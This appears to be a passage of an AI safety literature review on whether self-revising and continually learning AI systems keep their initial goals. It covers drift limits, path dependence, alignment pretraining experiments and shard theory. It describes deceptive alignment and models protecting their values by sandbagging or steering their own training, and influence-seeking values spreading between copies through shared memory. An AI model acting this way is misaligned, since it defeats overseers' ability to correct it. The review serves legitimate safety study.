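A better check is a test that had no part in selecting the changes. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. The SWE-bench improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, the score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. These results are good evidence that the agents had learned something general about coding, but they provide no evidence about traits that neither benchmark measures. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark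 misses properties such as safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify the problem. They kept a record of every code change for people to inspect, and they suggest building in a part that agents cannot modify and that can stop the rest of the system.

Another reply is to limit how far each revision may move the learner. Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, add such a limit to SEAL-style edits. Before accepting an edit, their system measures how much it would make the model forget. If the result exceeds a budget, the system looks for the largest scaled-down version of the edit that stays within it, and rejects the edit if even a small version does not. They compared three measures of forgetting:

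- the drop in correct answers to questions from earlier edits
- the loss of confidence in the model's own answers
- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities before and after the edit

Over eight successive edits, the model performed best under the limit based on correct answers, although its output probabilities had moved about equally far under all three limits. Two models can therefore change by the same amount but differ in what they retain. The comparison is small, and Hoy and Celik report the better of two evaluations for each measure.

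Limiting the loss from each edit does not keep the total loss small. If each of eight edits may lower accuracy by up to 7 percentage points from the previous model, together they may lower it by up to 56. Comparing each new model with the original would prevent this, but it would also hold back useful learning.

*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) measures change from the starting point. A language model repeatedly revises its answers to 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness. After each revision, the system calculates a "Goal Drift Index", a weighted average of how far the new answer has moved from the first one in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution. The system is designed to stop if the index passes 0.44, if the answer breaks every rule in an explicit set, or if quality seems likely to decline. Quality scores rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics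 and 3.8% in truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The answers broke no rules in coding or mathematics, but the truthfulness tasks produced 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications.

This is weak evidence that such safeguards work. Sahoo and colleagues did not run the process without the safeguards, and say only that it "would likely exhibit substantially higher drift". Their figures also conflict. They give the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the number of tasks used to set the thresholds as both 6 and 18. They count 3,780 cycles, or 20 per task, although most tasks supposedly converged and stopped much earlier.

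The index is a poor measure of changing goals. A model that replaces a wrong first answer with a right one gets a higher drift score than a model that repeats its mistake. The experiment also used prompts to revise answers, so it provides little evidence about a learner whose weights or learning rule change. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that measuring distance from the starting model may not reveal misalignment that was already there.

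## Whether early training leaves lasting marks on neural networks

A model's initial misalignment would matter less if further training reliably replaced what the network learned early on. Whether it does depends on path dependence, which is how much the order and accidents of training, and not only the data and objective, affect the final model. If path dependence is low, knowing the data and objective is enough to forecast the bias a network will end up with, but if it is high, the forecast also requires knowing what happened during training.

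### Two scenarios for trained goals

In his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes two extremes of path dependence in training. When path dependence is high, similar training runs can produce very different models, because what a network learns early affects what it can easily learn next. When it is low, training nearly always finds the simplest model that fits the data.

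Hubinger applies this to three kinds of model that all behave perfectly during training. The first has the goal its developers intended. The second has the goal of finding out what the developers want and doing it. The third, a deceptively aligned model, has a different goal and behaves well only so that training will not change that goal. Because all three fit the training data, inductive bias determines which one training produces.

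In the high path dependence scenario, a model picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal early in training. For example, if the coin in a video game always lies at the right edge of the screen, the model may learn to go right. If training corrects these substitutes to match the intended goal before the model understands how it is trained, deception brings no extra reward and the intended goal is stable. Hubinger thinks the model will probably understand its training first. A small change can then turn the rough substitutes into long-term goals, which the model pursues by pretending to have the intended goal. Since any long-term goal earns the same reward this way, training would not replace the ones the model happened to form early on.

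If path dependence is low, the outcome of training depends on simplicity rather than timing, so every run would end with much the same goal. Simplicity would favour deceptive models, because they can have any long-term goal, however simple, while a complicated intended goal takes a long description. A preference for models that compute less would favour honest ones, since deception takes extra steps of reasoning, but Hubinger expects this preference to be weak because models chosen for speed generalise badly.

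Hubinger expects deception whether path dependence is high or low, while calling the analysis a simplified story. The two scenarios differ more in what developers could do about it. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a follow-up post, says that checks and corrections halfway through training are most useful when path dependence is high. When it is low, a late reorganisation of the network can remove whatever the check found. High path dependence also has a drawback, because two companies with slightly different training procedures could end up with models that behave differently.

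The post splits path dependence into eight questions, such as how much runs differ, whether early circuits survive, and whether a half-trained model predicts the finished one. It suggests, without proof, that the answers are correlated. That correlation could easily fail. A network might go through the same stages in every run but discard its early circuits each time. Other runs would then predict the result better than the network's own half-trained state. One commenter doubted that a single answer holds for all of machine learning and suggested treating path dependence as something developers can choose when they design a training process.

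### Evidence from smaller networks

The older evidence is mixed. Hubinger cites an experiment in which McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT (trained it further on a narrower task) many times on the same data. Some copies generalised almost identically and others completely differently. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, it can succeed in one run and learn almost nothing in another with the same set-up.

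As evidence against lasting marks, Hubinger cites grokking, in which a network makes no visible progress on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on the right algorithm. Mingard and others compared how often training finds a particular solution with how often randomly chosen weights that fit the data implement it. The two frequencies were similar, so the route through training seemed to have little effect on which solution the network reached. *Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference paper, compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks. Its title suggests that the two routes can lead to the same features stored in different ways.

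In animals, some abilities must develop during a critical period or remain permanently impaired. Achille, Rovere and Soatto reported similar periods in neural networks in 2019. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites their work as evidence that early training may shape inductive biases irreversibly, but adds that nobody has investigated this systematically. Its open problems include which abilities have critical periods and how much a model's generalisation depends on its random initial weights.

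Some evidence suggests that large language models trained on the same data end up alike. A commenter on the path dependence post notes that induction heads, circuits that help a model continue a repeated pattern, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Studies from 2025 found training surprisingly stable across random seeds. But a few matching runs are weak evidence that rare outcomes don't occur. If one run in ten produced a different goal, there would be a 59% chance of not seeing it in five runs, and about a 4% chance of not seeing it in 30.

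### Pretraining text about how AI systems behave

Language models learn mostly in pretraining, when they predict huge amounts of text. That text includes fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI could deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality data. They trained one model on this data unaltered and another with nearly all text about AI removed. For others, they added synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and acted either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the data when spread throughout training. Some versions received them only in a final billion tokens, half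 of which were synthetic.

Each model then answered questions that offered a good action and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Every model also went through the same post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training used 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

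| Pretraining text about AI | Bad choices before post-training | Bad choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Mostly removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 0.9% | 14.4% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad behaviour added at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |

Documents about good behaviour, added throughout, cut bad choices by 35.5 percentage points before post-training and by 28.6 points after it, so about 81% of the effect survived. The figure after post-training is for models told "You are an AI assistant", the instruction closest to the wording used before post-training. With other instructions, between 61% and 74% of the effect survived.

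Documents about bad behaviour had less lasting effects. Training the model on them at the end raised bad choices by 28.8 points, of which 6.5 remained after post-training. Training on them throughout left the model 14 points better than the unaltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. The early text did have a lasting effect in this case, but it was the opposite of what tests before post-training would have suggested.

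The researchers had written the documents around the scenarios in these questions, so the models could have learned specific answers. They therefore also tested the models on 1,503 questions based on textbooks, for which they had written no documents. Documents about good behaviour cut bad choices on the textbook questions from 39.6% to 5.9% before post-training, and the gap remained large afterwards. Still, the textbook questions covered similar dangers. Uplifting stories about kind and loyal AI systems had much less effect than the documents, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this may be mainly because the documents resembled the tests.

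### Objections to the pretraining result

The most serious weakness is that Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per model, so their error bars cover different wordings of the questions but not different training runs. A gap of nearly 30 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the odd result for bad behaviour could be. The models also picked between two written options, which is weak evidence of what they would do over a long task with real tools.

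The post-training was milder than what leading companies use. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly dealt with people misusing a model, not with a model deceiving people or seeking power. The effect may have persisted partly because nothing in post-training countered it.

A deeper objection is that none of these tests can distinguish a model that is truly well-behaved from one that is only pretending. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) argues that a model entering post-training could take "AI assistant" to mean either kind of character. Both would act the same way in post-training, so post-training could not correct a wrong guess. This makes pretraining more important, but a document about an AI that behaves well can also fit both characters. The documents Tice and colleagues used did explain why the AI rejected the bad option, which is some evidence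 against pretence, but their multiple-choice questions could not show which character a model had learned.

### Whether values have to come early

Tice and colleagues found that adding half a billion synthetic tokens at the end of training worked almost as well as spreading 5.5 billion throughout. Timing mattered much more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). A language model wrote short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written set of values. One 3-billion-parameter model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another of the same size only in the last stage. Both learned from exactly the same tokens overall, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of their order.

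On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the early model chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. The late model did no better than a model that had never seen the comments. In a smaller version of the experiment, using 1.7-billion-parameter models and a fifth of the data, the gap was only about 4 points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model.

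The early model's advantage appeared on the dilemmas only if the post-training conversations were in the same style as the comments. Minder and colleagues then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All of them made worse choices afterward, but the early model still did best. The chemistry training also raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, but mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

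Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training cannot install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. This conclusion is too strong for an experiment with one configuration, a fairly small set of post-training conversations and no reinforcement learning. Their results and those of Tice and colleagues may both be right if late text is enough to teach behaviour in familiar situations but early text is needed for that behaviour to carry over to unfamiliar ones, though nobody has tested this directly.

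Starting safety training as early as possible isn't always best. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that, with ordinary methods of generating text, models were safest when safety training began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. With a generation method designed for safety, starting immediately gave the most robust results. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that behaviours learned in pretraining are harder to remove in post-training than the other way round. Pretraining therefore seems to have a lasting influence, but earlier training doesn't always have a stronger effect.

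### Differences that tests do not reveal

Two models can get the same test results and still respond differently to more training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text or critiques of unsafe answers. After the same fine-tuning, all six scored within about one point of each other on refusing harmful requests, following instructions and general ability.

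The researchers next trained both copies to give answers that people prefer, which tends to weaken refusals. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 percentage points and the safety-text copy's by 24.0, a difference that was consistent across three seeds. The same pattern appeared when they used reinforcement learning to teach the copies to find greatest common divisors, a task unrelated to safety. The web-text copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety-text copy's by 6.1, although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

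The order of the texts suggests that this effect came from the most recent training rather than from a hidden mark left by early training. When a model was trained on web text and then safety text, its refusal rate later fell by an average of 21 points. When it was trained on the same texts in the opposite order, the rate fell by 36 points, about as much as if it had never seen the safety text.

The mark was also fainter after longer pretraining. The safety text preserved about 9 points of refusal after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, but only about half a point after 4 trillion. Making up the same share of the longer training would take about 40 billion tokens of safety text. The copy trained on safety text also refused harmless requests more often.

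*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a similar delayed effect with a different cause. Some models saw a little of the data for a specialised skill during pretraining and others did not. Both groups performed about equally well after training on that skill, so a test at release would not have distinguished them. After one more round of training on something else, the models with early exposure often kept much more of the skill.

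### When a network becomes slower to learn

Long training can also leave a network less able to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This loss differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned. Dohare and others showed in a 2024 paper that image networks tend to lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that small networks lose it sooner.

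*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tests for the same effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding vocabulary embeddings. The researchers trained the models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the sequence for up to 48 cycles. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it. They reset the optimizer before each language, so any slowdown had to come from the model's weights.

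All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse from the first cycle onwards, while one with 83 million parameters got worse only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Larger models lasted longer, but doubling a model's size less than doubled how long it could train before getting worse. Models that saw all the languages mixed together also lost plasticity, so abrupt changes of task are not the only cause.

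These models are tiny by current standards, and the results do not show that a commercial model would reach this point. The measure may also miss early losses. Knowing other languages helps a model learn Vietnamese, so its score can improve even while its ability to learn is declining.

### Telling three effects apart

A network that keeps an old habit after new training might have a persistent bias, a bias that the new training has covered up but that can return, or a weakened ability to learn. To illustrate the difference with a simple model, suppose a trait is the sum of a slow part and a fast part, and pretraining has set the slow part to 10 and the fast part to 0.

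- If later data have no bearing on the trait, it stays at 10. The bias persists.
- If post-training pushes the trait to 0, it may do so mainly through the fast part, leaving the slow part at 8 and the fast part at −8. If unrelated training then halves the fast part, the trait goes back up to 4. The bias returns.
- If the network has lost plasticity, the same push might only move the trait from 10 to 9. The network would be just as slow to learn things that have nothing to do with the trait.

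Tice and colleagues cite earlier work by Ji and others on elasticity, an effect in which biases return. They looked for it by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions. The models made bad choices about as often as they had after post-training and did not revert to earlier levels. This is only modest evidence against elasticity, because post-training had changed some of the models very little and left them little to revert to.

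One experiment could separate all three effects. Researchers would pretrain three groups of models, with several seeds in each, on text that favours a trait, text that favours its opposite, or text that favours neither. They would then:

1. Train a copy of each model on an unfamiliar language and compare its speed with that of a model with much less pretraining.
2. Train the originals towards the opposite trait until all the groups score the same, and record how much training each one needs.
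3. Continue training on unrelated data and measure the trait at regular intervals.

| Effect | Learning the new language | Reaching the opposite trait | Unrelated training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias persists | Normal speed | Slow only for models that started with the trait | Little change |
| Bias returns | Normal speed | Normal speed for all groups | Only models that started with the trait move back towards it |
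| Ability to learn is lost | Slow for all groups | Slow for all groups | Little change |

The group with neither trait is essential because unrelated training tends to weaken what a model learned recently, whatever it learned earlier. For example, both copies in the main comparison by Lu and colleagues lost refusals. If all three groups regressed by the same amount, the cause would be ordinary forgetting rather than the return of an old bias. A model could also show more than one effect, such as a persistent bias and generally slower learning.

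Five seeds per group would mean training 15 models, which would cost about $525,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid. That would show typical behaviour fairly well but miss many rare outcomes. It would also fix the pretraining data in advance, as all of these language-model experiments did, so it would not test a system that influences its own later data, which could be more path dependent.

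## Whether values change in the way learned priors do

A system that influences its own later data may change what it pursues as well as what it expects. A value is whatever makes an agent prefer one outcome to another when it could bring about either. The theorems about self-revising learners mostly concern beliefs, so they apply to values only if values change in a similar way.

Researchers have made three forecasts about what happens to an agent's values as it keeps learning. Some expect the agent to protect the values it already has. Some expect its values to move towards whatever its continued training rewards. Others expect it to compress its values into fewer, broader ones.

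### What can correct a value

Suppose an AI system plans routes for delivery vans. It believes that the coast road is faster than the motorway, and it cares about arriving on time but not about whether drivers get a break. If the belief is false, arrival times will correct it, but they will never correct the indifference to breaks. That would take feedback that depends on breaks, such as a score that counts them or complaints from drivers.

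This contrast between beliefs and values has exceptions. False beliefs can also escape correction, as with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, which never takes the action that would prove it wrong. And a reward that depends on breaks can change the system's attitude to them. But evidence about the coast road supports the same answer whoever collects it, while one employer may reward the system for protecting breaks and another for cutting them. More feedback could therefore move two copies of the system further apart in their values.

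An agent also has a reason to correct its false beliefs, because they make it worse at achieving its goals, but it has no such reason to correct a value. A version of the route planner that sometimes allowed late arrivals so that drivers could rest would be worse by the planner's present standards. The Gödel machine has the same problem because it evaluates any new utility function by the old one.

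Learning from reward can also be much slower than learning from evidence. The Bayesian learner in the marble example could overcome odds of a million to one against the truth after about 32 bags, because each bag changed the odds of even the hypothesis to which it gave a low probability. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the agent has tried, or behaviour similar to it. If the route planner has a one-in-a-million chance of scheduling a break on any trip, the chance that it will schedule any breaks in 10,000 trips is only about 1%. Training will therefore usually have no breaks to reinforce, however large the reward for them.

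One part of a value is a prior in the ordinary sense. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher interviewed on the podcast AXRP, says that people have values both as "priors over their generative model", which affect which plans come to mind, and as preferences between those plans. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out.

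The options an agent thinks of can matter as much as its preferences among them. Suppose the route planner now thinks of five plans and picks its favourite, and each plan has a 1% chance of including a break. Even if it always prefers plans with breaks, it will choose one less than 5% of the time. The results about entrenched concepts apply most directly to this part of a value, since an agent gets no feedback on plans it never thinks of.

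Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, objected that some plans come to mind because they are easy or familiar, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that people treat parts of their planning as values when they and those around them endorse those parts. A programmer might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript than at Python, but would want to remain a good person.

### Values that protect themselves

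Pope and another AI researcher, Alex Turner, developed shard theory, which holds that reward makes the computations that led to it more likely to run in similar situations. A child who reaches for a juice pouch and enjoys the juice becomes more likely to reach for one next time. These computations grow into "shards", which become active in particular situations and compete to determine what the agent does. On this view, the child comes to value juice, not the reward signal in the brain. These values then affect where the child goes, what it pays attention to and how it interprets what happens, which corresponds to D(t) depending on p(t) in the general form of the loop.

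Some of this protection arises without foresight. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect in reinforcement learning, in which the solution a model learns can depend on which strategies it happens to explore first. A strategy that gains an early lead brings the model more of the experience that extends that lead, as in the self-reinforcing urn.

An agent that understands its own training could also protect its values on purpose. For example, a robot that values tidiness might have a choice between a job that rewards tidying and one that offers more reward for working fast, whatever mess that makes. If it foresees that the second job would turn it into a robot that leaves a mess, it has a reason to refuse. If it can't refuse, it could work slowly, giving up reward so that training doesn't reinforce haste.

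There are early signs that language models can reason this way. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that the model occasionally considered, unprompted, how its actions might affect later training. In some cases it reasoned that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The goals it was protecting seemed to be ones its developers would approve of, though a model could protect bad goals in the same way. The paper does not show that this reasoning succeeds in preserving a model's goals.

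People often keep their values for decades, perhaps partly because most of them live among others who go on rewarding much the same conduct. This stability may therefore be weaker evidence for shard theory than it seems. Pope agrees that such feedback from others shapes what people want to keep in themselves. An AI system with far more power than the people around it might receive much less of it.

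Researchers could test whether agents protect their values from change by giving two groups the same values and the same new reward, and letting only one group choose its own tasks. If the agents could foresee the effects of their choices and both groups' values still changed equally fast, that would count against the forecast that they do. It would also count against the forecast if agents that started with very different values all ended up with the same values under the same reward, even when they had every opportunity to avoid it.

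### Values that follow the reward

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series called *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, predicts that reward will have the stronger influence. Before release, a company can remove training tasks that encourage bad behaviour and add ones that encourage good behaviour. But an agent that learns on the job gets most of its training from work that nobody chose for its effect on behaviour, so the essay predicts that the agent will become "more like the kind of agent that scores well" at that work.

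People change this way too. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, salespeople often get better at manipulation, and writers who depend on clicks may drift towards whatever attracts attention. The essay's closest example from AI is a 2026 experiment by Wang and others, in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. An agent could learn this without any change in its deeper values, so the example is clearer evidence of a poor incentive than of a change in values.

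The researcher Steven Byrnes is mainly concerned with AI that would learn the way the human brain does. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) attributes human intelligence to a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which Byrnes considers different from language models and more powerful. People's brains keep learning throughout life. An AI that worked the same way would keep responding to its reward signals for as long as it ran, so its developers could not settle its values before release.

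How far values can move depends partly on whether developers limit the agent's distance from the version they tested. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* also suggests giving a model a little character training each day before it returns to work. Suppose each day's work moves a trait one unit away from where the developers want it, and each night's training removes a tenth of the distance. The distance then levels off at about ten units before training and nine after it. If training removed half the distance each night, it would level off at two units before training and one after. Regular correction can stop a value from drifting further without fully restoring it, as long as the training covers the drifting trait.

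The same reward can also strengthen different motives, such as wanting to help the user or wanting a high score. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) describes how an attempt to influence which motive is strengthened might backfire. Some models follow automated graders to the letter but pay more attention to people's intentions. If developers removed the models' knowledge of automated graders, the habit of following graders literally might become tied to a broader motive and spread to work for people. Puria does not consider this the most likely outcome, but the possibility shows why knowing the reward is not enough to predict the value a model learns.

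The forecast would be in doubt if agents kept a value through long training that penalised it, even though they had often tried the alternative that brought more reward. They need to have tried the alternative because reward can't strengthen behaviour that never occurs.

### How a trait spreads during reinforcement learning

Most arguments about which motives training will favour have been qualitative. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

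A related calculation shows how training can make a trait more common even when nobody rewards it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from the study of evolution. Its main quantities are:

- s, the trait score of an answer, such as 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't
- T, the average trait score over all prompts and answers
- ω, the factor by which a training step multiplies an answer's probability.

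Probabilities add up to one before and after the step, so the average of ω is 1. The new average trait score is the old average of ω × s. Subtracting the old score gives

T(t+1) − T(t) = average of (ω × s) − (average of ω) × (average of s) = Cov(ω, s).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. The full Price equation has a second term for traits that change between generations. That term is zero here because a given answer always has the same score.

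Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and 30% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones flatter the user. Then 20% of all answers are flattering. A training step multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.8, so the flattering share rises to 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.22. If training continues like this until every answer is correct, 30% will be flattering, even though the reward never depended on flattery.

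In one set of simulations, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* kept the rewards fixed and changed which answers had the trait. Reward followed the same path every time, while the trait's path varied.

The Price equation describes a change correctly but needs ω, which depends on how the network learns. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) calculates the response at the very start of training, when the model follows the gradient of expected reward:

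initial rate of change in the trait = the sum over k of μ(k) × z(k) × r(k).

Here k indexes the independent directions in which training can change the model's behaviour. Along direction k, the trait varies by z(k) and the reward by r(k), and μ(k) measures how readily a gradient step moves the model in that direction. The paper compares this with Lande's equation in genetics, in which a trait's response to selection also depends on the variation available.

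A trait can be positively correlated with reward and still become less common if the network learns fastest in the direction where the trait gets in the way of reward. Suppose z × r is 0.5 in one direction, where μ is 0.1, and −0.1 in another, where μ is 2. The covariance is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, but the initial response is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so the trait declines.

### Why variety may favour general strategies

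A simple model shows how varied training could favour a general strategy over specialised habits. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds and each environment has its own habit. Each round multiplies the weight of the habit for that round's environment by 1.02. It also multiplies the weight of a general strategy, such as working out what the grader wants, by 1.01, whatever the environment. The general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit.

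| Number of environments | Rounds in each | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 19 million to 1 for the habit |
| 10 | 100 | 2.9 to 1 for the general strategy |
| 100 | 10 | 17 to 1 for the general strategy |

Total training is the same in all three cases, so dividing it among more environments gives each habit less practice, while the general strategy benefits from every round.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, uses its own toy model to reach a similar conclusion, that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate however unlikely it is at the start. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. A low initial probability may therefore not be enough to keep a motive out.

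A comment on *Physics of RL* points out that this result depends on learning in one environment transferring to the others. Without transfer, the general strategy in the ten-environment example would gain only 100 rounds' worth of weight in each, and the odds would be about 2,700 to 1 against it. The commenter adds that thinking explicitly about reward may help a model find better strategies, so this motive could improve faster than others even if it began as a poor guide.

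We can't tell from this argument which general strategy will win. Honesty and following instructions also work in many environments, if the graders reward them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that training on beneficial traits improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training, so transfer can help developers.

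Evidence about reward-seeking itself is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model and found that those with more reinforcement learning sided more with their grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Differences in the variety of training environments could explain this, but so could many other differences between the models. A better test would vary only the number of environments, keep compute fixed and measure how much learning transfers. If general strategies became no more common despite strong transfer, the prediction would be wrong.

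### Values compressed into simpler ones

An agent's values might also change because it thinks about them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher quoted in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, calls this "value systematization". The agent comes to see its old values as "examples or special cases of other simpler and more broadly-scoped values". Ngo's main example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Ngo compares this with the way relativity gives clear answers where older theories of physics gave none.

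Systematizing values could have good or terrible results. It may lead someone to extend their moral concern to animals. It could also lead an extreme negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering, to favour killing everyone.

Systematization resembles what DreamCoder does when it replaces a pattern found in many programs with one routine. Suppose an agent has 30 moral judgements that take 20 bits each to store, or 600 bits in total. It then finds an 80-bit principle that gives the same verdict in 25 of the cases. If it stores the principle and keeps the other five judgements as exceptions, it needs only 180 bits. A different principle might have saved as much, so which one the agent adopts could depend on which it found first.

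The comparison with DreamCoder fails for the exceptions. A moral agent could save another 100 bits by dropping the five judgements that don't fit its principle, and it may decide that they were mistakes, as a scientist might discard five faulty measurements. Unless it gets feedback on those cases, nothing outside the agent will contradict it. DreamCoder can't save bits this way, because a program that gives the wrong output for a task doesn't solve it. A new principle also changes what the agent counts as a solution, whereas a new routine only changes how easily DreamCoder finds one.

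An experiment could look for compression by measuring the length of the shortest set of principles that predicts an agent's choices, before and after many rounds of reflection. If the length stayed the same, or the agent kept all its exceptions, that would be evidence against systematization. The measurement would have to use the agent's actions, since an agent could learn to describe its conduct in simple principles without changing how it acts.

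### Reflection whose results are saved

One objection is that an agent needs to think about how to reach its goals, not about whether they are worth reaching. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* replies that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and the same habit of thought could extend to higher goals. The essay grants that other researchers disagree, but gives several things that might prompt it:

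- An agent that should be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases in which these goals conflict, and may put one of them above the others.
- Developers may ask for reflection. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and come to endorse them.
- In unfamiliar situations, people's wishes may be too unclear to follow without asking what they ought to want.
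- A new picture of the world can undermine an old value. The philosopher Derek Parfit, after concluding that personal identity involves nothing beyond psychological continuity, argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people.

Until recently, whatever a language model concluded about its goals disappeared at the end of the conversation. With lasting memory, an agent can save its conclusion and start from it next time. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 leads to a far-reaching change of mind. Without memory, each change affects only the conversation in which it occurs. If all copies of the agent save their conclusions to a shared memory, then after 50,000 conversations there is a 99% chance that the memory contains at least one such change, which every later copy can read.

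Developers would have a better chance of noticing this if agents reasoned and stored their memories in ordinary language. Demski's proposal for learning norms at every level would also let people's feedback affect how the agent reflects, but the agent could still settle on different norms depending on where it started.

### Values that spread through shared memory

Shared memory also allows values to compete. A value can become common because it spreads easily between copies of an agent, even if no single copy would have arrived at it through training or reflection. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes an early, indirect form of this, in which some chatbot personas persuaded users to share prompts that recreate the personas in other conversations. Coding agents that work from the same file of notes can pass values to each other more directly.

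The essay also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen that influence-seeking values are especially likely to spread. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to give future copies the same values, because they will then work for the same ends, while an agent that only wants to finish today's task has no such reason. Mallen also argues that most influence-seeking values are dangerous.

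Suppose one copy in 1,000 has an influence-seeking value. In each generation, copies with this value pass it on to an average of 1.5 successors each, while those with ordinary values pass theirs on to one. After 20 generations, about 77% of copies will have the influence-seeking value. If people found and deleted a third of the notes that carry it, the average would fall to one and its share would stop growing. A modest difference in how well people check the memory could therefore determine whether the value becomes common.

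Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that an ambitious goal might need to arise only once. It could arise by chance or from an unusually ambitious task. It could also arise in an agent that learned in training to seek reward, finds that this makes little sense after release, and starts to reflect on what else to pursue.

Developers would find it hard to check for such values before release. Mallen notes that they could create an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of events that build up over months of use. Text memories are easier to inspect than changes to weights, but also easier for an agent to copy elsewhere.

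Values could also spread without any agent trying to spread them. Copies will keep a note that helps them work, along with any attitude it expresses, much as flattery spread with correct answers. Researchers could separate the two explanations by filling a shared memory with equally useful notes that express different harmless values. Only some of these values, such as wanting a project to continue for many years, would give an agent a reason to influence its successors. If those values spread no faster than the rest, that would be evidence against Mallen's argument.

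## What has been measured in models that keep learning

Most of these forecasts about values rest on argument and small simulations. Since 2025, researchers have measured how changes to weights, memory or the contents of a long session affect language models. Nearly all of these experiments took place in laboratories, so their relevance depends on how released systems learn.

### How far released systems learn

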